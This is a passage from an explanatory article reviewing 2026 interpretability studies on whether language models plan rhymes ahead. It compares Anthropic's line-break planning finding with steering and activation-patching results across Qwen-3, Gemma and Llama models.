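Hanna and Ameisen published their study in April 2026. The team wasn't independent, because Ameisen had also worked on both of Anthropic's papers. The study set a demanding standard by requiring causal evidence of both forward and backward planning. This standard stops researchers from counting any trace of a future word as a plan, although it isn't a preregistration.

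Hanna and Ameisen used five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and began with a task simpler than poetry, choosing "a" or "an" before a noun such as "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its graphs contained features for the planned noun. When they set those features to zero, "an" became less likely. When a model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not.

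Those results show that the method can detect backward planning in these models, so a failure to find it in the couplets is harder to blame on the method.

For the couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, from coming of age to wildlife. The 14-billion-parameter model completed them with a full rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid."

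In the larger models, the graphs usually showed the following sequence:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. Partway through, features become active that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" are active.
4. The model copies the sound forward, and it promotes a word that rhymes.

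Steering experiments supported this account. When the researchers made the features for an approaching line ending five times as strong near the start of a line, most models rhymed more than two words early. When the researchers suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had previously rhymed.

To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The researchers count this as forward planning, but they changed a sound rather than a candidate word, so the result is open to the same doubt as last-word steering.

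Their test of backward planning compared two versions of each second line, one the model wrote normally and one it wrote under steering. They removed the last word from both and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled the gap. If steering had made the earlier words lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily with the steered line. It found the rhyme about equally well with either line. Without steering, the model completed the steered lines with the *original* rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the earlier words but hadn't made them fit the new rhyme much better.

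The researchers found some signs of planning over shorter distances. A few of the largest model's graphs contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like this in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the corresponding word, such as "had a recurring dream". Only about 10% of the largest model's attempts included the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after using simpler ways to improve its predictions.

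### Which models read the rhyme from the line break

In May 2026, Ma and Rui published tests of 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, and in every size of Gemma-3, they could decode the coming rhyme word better from the line break than from the first word after it. But when they replaced the line break's activations at every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched rhyme in 67% of lines and no other model did so in more than 7%. Most of the other models switched rhyme when the researchers instead replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did so in 75% of lines.

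In Gemma-3-27B, the influence passes from that last word to the line break about halfway through the network's layers. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which recovered about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer replacement. The result resembles the finding in Claude, but they measured whether the new line rhymed with the new sound, which doesn't show that the line break holds a particular word, as it seems to in Claude. The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts.

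### Criteria registered before the runs

Jacopin came closest to preregistering a test of the original result, after announcing that he had replicated it. In April 2026, he reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) that steering worked at a single position in two small open models, just as it had in Claude. According to a correction in July, the position was different. In Claude it was the line break before the line, but in the small models it was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the word the model was about to write.

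In September, Jacopin split Anthropic's result into three claims that could be true or false independently. He tested them on four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders.

| Claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | Yes, but that position is at or next to the end of the prompt |
| The position is the line break before the line | No |
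| Features for the planned word are active there | None found |

If the other two claims fail, the claim about a single position is compatible with improvisation, because intervening on a model just before it writes a word can change that word directly. Jacopin found that even randomly chosen features had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, although that effect was much smaller. The location of the greatest effect is therefore little evidence about planning.

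Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. For a fairer test, Jacopin stopped the prompt at the line break after the third line of a poem and let the model write the whole fourth line. He wrote down beforehand how he would interpret the possible results. If no features at the line break anticipated the rhyme, and steering there didn't change the last word, he would interpret this as the model improvising. If such features did appear and steering them redirected the line, he would conclude that his earlier steering had used the wrong features.

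He sampled 8,640 lines. Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but mostly on the first word of the line rather than the rhyme. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma-2-2B, injecting "around" made 703 lines begin with that word, while none did without steering. Most lines kept their original rhyme. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" still rhymes with "about" in the third line.

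By the registered measure, lines in that set with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 of 720. The other three combinations of model and transcoder showed almost no change. Jacopin noticed that this measure was too lenient a test of planning, because it counted a line as a success even if it began with "around" and repeated the word at the end. He recounted the lines under five stricter rules and labelled the recount exploratory because he had chosen the rules after seeing the data.

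The label is useful, because the rules aren't equally good. Leaving out lines that end in the injected word itself gives 17 successes without steering and 23 with it, a difference that chance easily explains. The strictest rule leaves out every line that contains the injected word anywhere, and it gives 17 and 0. Jacopin takes falls of this kind to mean that steering removes rhymes that the model would have produced by itself. But only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack the word "around". At the unsteered rate, the expected number of successes among them is

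17 × (17 / 715) ≈ 0.4

so a count of zero shows almost nothing. The conclusion that steering didn't redirect the rhyme survives, because it doesn't depend on that rule.

All of these tests relied on a transcoder, which can miss a plan. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic had found its features by tracing a graph, and the two methods tend to find different kinds of feature. So he ran another registered test that used no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced all the activations at one poem's line break with those from the other. In Gemma-2-2B, the rhyme moved in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Chance could explain that difference (p = 0.12), and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the two line breaks did differ, so the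 line break carried some information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme.

This is the most direct evidence that a small model's line break doesn't control its rhyme, but it covers only one model. The Llama model rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work.

Jacopin's registration is also weaker than the kind Nosek's team recommends. He says he registered the criteria before the runs but names no independent registry, so readers largely have to take his word for the order. The 8,640 lines also followed a smaller run, with 20 lines per condition, that had given similar results. One registered prediction, that random features would never make the target word more than ten times as likely, failed in two of three cases because the word was so improbable to begin with. He replaced that criterion with one based on absolute probability and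 disclosed the change. Nosek and colleagues argue that a plan with openly reported deviations still deserves more confidence than no plan, and here it lets readers see a failed prediction that Jacopin could otherwise have left out.

Jacopin reads his result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation. In an earlier version of the paper, he had concluded that the small models improvise. The reviewers objected that he had shown only that he couldn't find a plan, and he accepted the point.

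### Where the original guess holds

The studies agree better than their headlines suggest if one asks each of them whether changing the line break changes the rhyme.

| Study | Models | Does changing the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | Clearly in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5, from 0.6 to 14 billion | Not tested directly; the graphs lead back to the end of the first line |
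| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6 to 70 billion | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | 4, from 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No |

A forecast of "no" for each of Ma and Rui's 14 models would have been right 13 times. Size alone doesn't explain the exceptions, since Gemma-2-9B uses its line break and a Llama model almost eight times as large doesn't. Differences in design or training must also matter, but none of these studies identifies which.

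A model that doesn't use the line break could still plan its rhyme by taking the sound from the first line and selecting a word early in the second. The evidence that lines lead towards their rhymes suggests that many models prepare at least a short phrase. But some models behave almost as the Anthropic team had expected. The Qwen-3 models mostly retrieve the sound near the end of the line, and Gemma-2-2B improvised its ending to the carrot couplet in the study by Nainani and colleagues.

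Improvisation was therefore a serious hypothesis, and it reasonably describes how several smaller models write a couplet. Batson's picture was roughly right for a less capable model but wrong for the one he was studying. The surprising result of March 2025 was about that one model, and the later studies give no reason to extend it to language models in general.

Jacopin asks what the smallest model is that reproduces Anthropic's whole result, including the planned-word features at the line break. Gemma-3-27B is the obvious candidate. Researchers would need to check whether, at the line break, it represents a word such as "rabbit" or only the sound that the word has to match.
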